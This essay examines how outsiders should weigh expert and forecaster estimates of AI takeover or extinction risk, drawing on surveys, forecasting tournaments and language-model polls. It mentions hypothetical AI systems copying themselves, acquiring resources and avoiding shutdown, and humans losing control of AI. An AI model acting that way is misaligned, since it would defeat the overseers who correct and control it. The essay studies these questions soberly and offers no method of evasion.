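An engineer tells a family that their balcony is about to collapse. They can't check her calculations, but they have good reason to stay off it if she knows about balconies in particular, her earlier warnings usually proved right, and other engineers have checked her work. A second engineer who agrees with her gives them much more additional reason if he has inspected the balcony himself than if he has only read her report, however well qualified he is.

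Experts who warn of a takeover meet only some of these conditions. They have published their reasons, and critics have examined them in detail, but the two sides still disagree. Nobody has a record of predicting takeovers. Some people have forecast AI capability well, but that is a different skill. Many of the experts also learned the arguments from the same few books and websites, so agreement among a hundred of them may be closer to one independent opinion than to a hundred.

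It isn't clear who the experts are, because the steps of the argument belong to different fields. A machine-learning researcher knows how training works, but may know no more than a layperson about whether governments would react in time. Superforecasters are good with probabilities, but they earned their reputation on questions that are settled within a few years. AI safety researchers have thought longest about the whole argument, though many chose the job because they were already worried. An outsider can learn about part of the problem from each group.

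### What do AI researchers say?

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of its 2023 survey, which invited about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues. Of the 2,778 who took part, 1,321 were asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. The middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent.

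AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. The median answer to the same question doubled to 10 percent, while the mean rose only to 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of the 1,489 people who answered put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more.

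A small change of opinion could have doubled the median, because people like round numbers and many answer exactly 5 or exactly 10 percent. If two in every hundred had said 5 percent instead of 10, the median across the three versions would have been below 10.

Headlines about the 2023 survey reported a 5 percent chance that AI could "wipe out humanity", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. But the question also covered disempowerment, and in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, says it isn't clear how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction. Some of their written comments suggest that extinction was only a small part. This makes the figure less useful for judging the risk of extinction and more useful for judging the risk of a takeover, although it also includes disasters that people cause by misusing AI.

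In the later AI Impacts survey, 83 percent of researchers had substantial or extreme concern about AI making it easier to spread false information over the next 30 years. Only 46 percent were that concerned about a powerful AI system with badly chosen goals. Portfolio mentions a different survey of over 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. These results don't contradict the median of 10 percent, because someone can believe a disaster has a 10 percent chance of happening and still worry more about a more immediate problem.

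### How much does the wording matter?

One of the three versions comes closer to asking about a takeover. It asked how likely "human inability to control" advanced AI systems was to cause extinction or similar disempowerment. In 2023, the median answer was 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for the general version. These medians are inconsistent, because every catastrophe that results from losing control of AI also results from AI advances. Different people answered each version, so no individual gave contradictory answers. Mentioning a cause probably made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

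The researchers' forecasts of AI progress are even less consistent. In the later survey, they gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. But when AI Impacts asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so it is hard to see why automating them all would take another 56 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a gap of more than 69 years in an earlier round.

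The biggest effect of wording appeared in an experiment that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its 2022 tournament. The institute first gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to state the risk of extinction from AI as "1 in X". Their answers were almost a million times lower than answers given in percentages. A difference that large would turn 5 percent into about 1 in 20 million.

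Grace doubts that AI researchers who say 5 percent mean something like one in a million, since someone who meant that but wanted a whole number would write 0 or 1. Many of her respondents also gave 10 percent or more, and it would be odd if all of them were confused in the same way. She adds that, as far as she knows, researchers have seen the effect only once. Her reply makes it unlikely that the survey's median really means practically zero, but it doesn't show that the answers are precise. The examples of lightning may also have pushed people's answers too low, just as percentages push them too high.

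### What about the people who didn't reply?

Only about one in ten of the researchers replied to the later survey, and 51 percent of those who replied put the chance at 10 percent or more. If everyone who didn't reply would have put it below 10 percent, the share among all the researchers would be only about 5 percent. It's unlikely that they would all have answered that way, but the survey alone can't rule it out.

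Grace gives several reasons to think that worried people didn't distort the 2023 results much. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. AI Impacts paid people to take part, and 95 percent of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. Only about 10 percent said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The median among people who had given these effects little or no thought was also 5 percent.

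This last result is good evidence against the charge that AI safety enthusiasts filled in the survey, but it also weakens the survey as expert testimony. A researcher who can't remember ever thinking about the subject, and who writes "5%" partway through a long questionnaire, hasn't examined the risk the way an engineer inspecting the balcony would.

The survey probably also has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used. These people may know more about the newest systems, and they have more money at stake.

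Grace herself claims only that the answers are rough guesses and that they disprove the common belief that nobody who works in AI is worried. The surveys support both claims well.

### What do forecasters say?

People in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament spent months exchanging arguments. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

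The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel of experts answered questions about catastrophe in May and June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of the world's people within five years. The median expert's estimate of the chance that AI directly causes one by 2100 depends on how fast AI improves before 2030.

| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
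|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers, late 2024 | The same | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | The same | 0.38% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is slow | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is rapid | The same | 10% |

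In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Someone who trusts the panel therefore still has to decide how fast she expects progress to be. She also has to remember that a takeover without mass deaths doesn't count as a catastrophe here, but a plague that terrorists made with AI might.

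The definition of a catastrophe matters a great deal. The same panel gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI will have caused an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, gives more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses as examples of a "catastrophic" outcome. The experts thought that 18 of 24 risks from AI each had more than a 10 percent chance of leading to such an outcome within five years if nothing changed. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion, so the 10 percent figure is not an estimate of the chance that the world ends.

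The panel's members also disagree with one another. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Nearly all the forecasts fell far short of claims by the heads of AI companies that superintelligence was imminent.

### Are calm experts uninformed?

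Someone choosing between experts who disagree can ask which of them know the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people, mostly academic researchers, about their opinions and their knowledge. Of these, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence, one of the two main claims in the argument for a takeover, or had only heard the name. Only 21 percent knew it fairly well or better. The least concerned respondents tended to be the least familiar with such ideas.

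The 77 percent figure is hard to interpret because 42 percent of respondents in the same survey agreed that AI scientists able to outperform humans were too far away to be worth worrying about. If everyone answered both questions, at least 19 percent agreed with both statements. They may have had a different danger in mind for each statement, or they may believe that researchers should worry so that other people don't have to.

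Field suggests that ignorance explains much of experts' lack of concern, and his figures are consistent with this. Of the people who knew about scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves), 15 percent thought we could always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of everyone else.

But people may also learn about something because they already worry about it. Doctors who know what a cytokine storm is are probably more worried about flu than most people, because they know what flu can do. People who know what "Mercury retrograde" means are probably also more worried than most about Mercury, but that's because hardly anyone else would bother to learn the term. So knowledge and worry can go together even when the worry is unfounded.

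Field's survey doesn't show which case AI resembles. The link between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks is also fairly weak. The correlation was −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other. Part of the link may be due to the AI safety researchers, who made up about one in ten participants and were both well informed and very concerned. Most of them came from the fellowship that funded the survey. Only about 10 percent of the people Field invited replied, and he accepts that those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

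He also had each participant read a short passage. Some passages warned about AI, while one was a magazine article that didn't mention catastrophe. Opinions hardly changed whichever passage people read. This is weak evidence against the theory that sceptics would worry if they heard the arguments, because participants read for only a few minutes.

### Who joins the worriers?

Even if nobody is dishonest, a community can end up with a one-sided view because of who joins it. Suppose 1,000 people read the case for expecting a takeover, and it convinces 100 of them. Fifty of those go to work on AI safety, along with 10 of the unconvinced. A reporter who surveys the field will find that five out of six workers believe the argument, though nine out of ten readers were unconvinced. The workers will spend their time developing arguments for the danger, while most of the people who could have found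 the flaws work on other things.

A public event at Harvard University shows how large the effect might be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares its audience with the researchers in the 2023 survey. Before the event, the audience's median answer was between 40 and 60 percent, compared with the researchers' 5 percent. The organisers had changed the question slightly and asked it more than two years later, so self-selection doesn't explain the whole gap. But it would be a mistake to count each frightened person in such an audience as a separate reason to be afraid.

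Selection can also work in the other direction. People who think AI will kill everyone may refuse to build it, which leaves AI companies and university departments with staff who are less worried. And every field selects for people who think its subject matters. Most seismologists think earthquakes matter, but we don't discount their warnings for that reason, because we can check their instruments. Selection is a reason to give less weight to the number of people who hold a view.

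One remedy is to bring the two sides together. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 experts who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks they read and discussed each other's arguments and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers might change their minds.

Hardly anyone's view changed much. At the end, the concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. One of the best questions the two groups found was whether independent testers would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the roughly 20-point gap between them by only about one percentage point.

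The two groups' forecasts for the distant future were much closer. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years at 30 percent, and the concerned group put it at 40 percent. They mainly disagreed about how soon AI would become powerful enough to do such harm, whether people would respond in time, and which side had the burden of proof.

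We can't say much about experts in general from only 22 participants. But the sceptics had spent weeks on the arguments, and the concerned group had spent the same weeks hearing the sceptics' best objections, so neither group held its view because it hadn't heard the other side.

### Who has something to gain?

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who researches cybersecurity at SentinelOne and sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls the doomsday arguments "sci-fi". In CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), he says they appeal to AI companies because they help with recruitment. Young researchers may well prefer a job that could save the world to ordinary product work.

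Jacob Coxon worked at OpenAI and Anthropic before he resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he says the fear is "not a marketing stunt" and that executives and senior researchers tone it down in public. Giving up his job is some evidence that he means it, but it doesn't show whether he is right, and his claim about what other people say in private is hard to check.

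Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, has published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, compares the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind tells viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her, SMARTmania reports. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are not a representative sample, with safety teams over-represented. The interviews show that some well-informed people are very worried, but not how many of their colleagues share this worry.

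Money can also favour the sceptics. Mechanize, Barnett and colleagues' AI company, sponsored Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a post that discusses how an outsider should treat the experts' estimates. Hanania discloses the sponsorship, and it doesn't make him wrong.

The most useful testimony comes from people who lose something by giving it. A tobacco company's scientist who says that cigarettes cause cancer is more convincing than a publicist who denies it. Likewise, an AI company employee who says the company should stop gives better evidence than one who says only that its next model will be frighteningly good.

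### Do 241 language models count as 241 opinions?

In November 2026, Kauk put AI Impacts' general question to 241 language models from 33 developers, five times each (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). The median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. In 88 percent of their answers, the models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause.

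The models' agreement is less impressive than it looks because they learned from much of the same human writing, including published surveys. About 18 percent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Companies also train their models in how to answer difficult questions, and a model that has learned to sound moderate will probably give a moderate number. Kauk concludes that the answers are not independent judgements.

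A standard formula shows how little such agreement can be worth. If $n$ people make equally good estimates, and the correlation between any two people's errors is $\rho$, their average is only as reliable as that of

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent people. With a correlation of 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, 241 models are worth about two independent opinions. The formula applies to people as well. If the errors of the 1,489 researchers in AI Impacts' later survey had a correlation of just 0.1, the researchers would be worth about 10 independent opinions.

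Kauk did find that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7 percent for the cheapest to 13 percent for the most expensive. The more expensive models might understand the danger better, or they might reproduce the experts' writing more faithfully. Kauk suggests training models without the published estimates to see whether their answers change. Until somebody does this, a person who already knows what the human experts think has little reason to change her mind because of the models.

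### What can an outsider do when experts disagree?

Hanania notes that a quarter of the researchers in AI Impacts' later survey gave 1 percent or less, and another quarter gave 25 percent or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything, so outsiders have no consensus to follow.

He overstates this. On the same figures, about three-quarters of the researchers put the chance at 1 percent or more, and about three-quarters at 25 percent or less. Most of them therefore reject both the view that the danger is practically zero and the near certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares. An outsider who holds either extreme view can't appeal to AI researchers in general and needs a reason to trust a particular minority of them.

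She could combine the opinions, but the result depends on how she does it. Suppose she trusts the two groups of 11 equally. The ordinary average of 20 percent and 0.12 percent is about 10 percent. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean, the square root of the two numbers multiplied together, which is about 1.5 percent. If she takes the ordinary average but gives the sceptics nine times as much weight, she gets 2.1 percent.

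She should also ask what the experts assume people will do. A doctor who says that a patient will probably recover may be assuming that he'll take the medicine. Similarly, one of Hanania's readers points out that some optimistic forecasters probably expect governments to restrict AI. If so, a government can't use their optimism as a reason to do nothing.

A 2 percent chance of extinction and a 17 percent chance both justify cheap measures to reduce it, but they can call for different decisions about expensive ones. In the earlier example with invented costs, the safety tests were worth paying for even at the sceptics' 0.12 percent. A worldwide halt was worth it only above 10 percent, and researchers disagree about whether the risk is that high.

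As one would expect from this, the researchers agree more about safety research than about the pace of progress. In the later survey, 72 percent wanted more research on AI safety. When AI Impacts asked what pace of progress would make them most optimistic, 34 percent chose a faster one, 34 percent a slower one, and 29 percent the current one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. The events of 2026 may have changed researchers' minds, or the two surveys may have reached different people and asked different questions.
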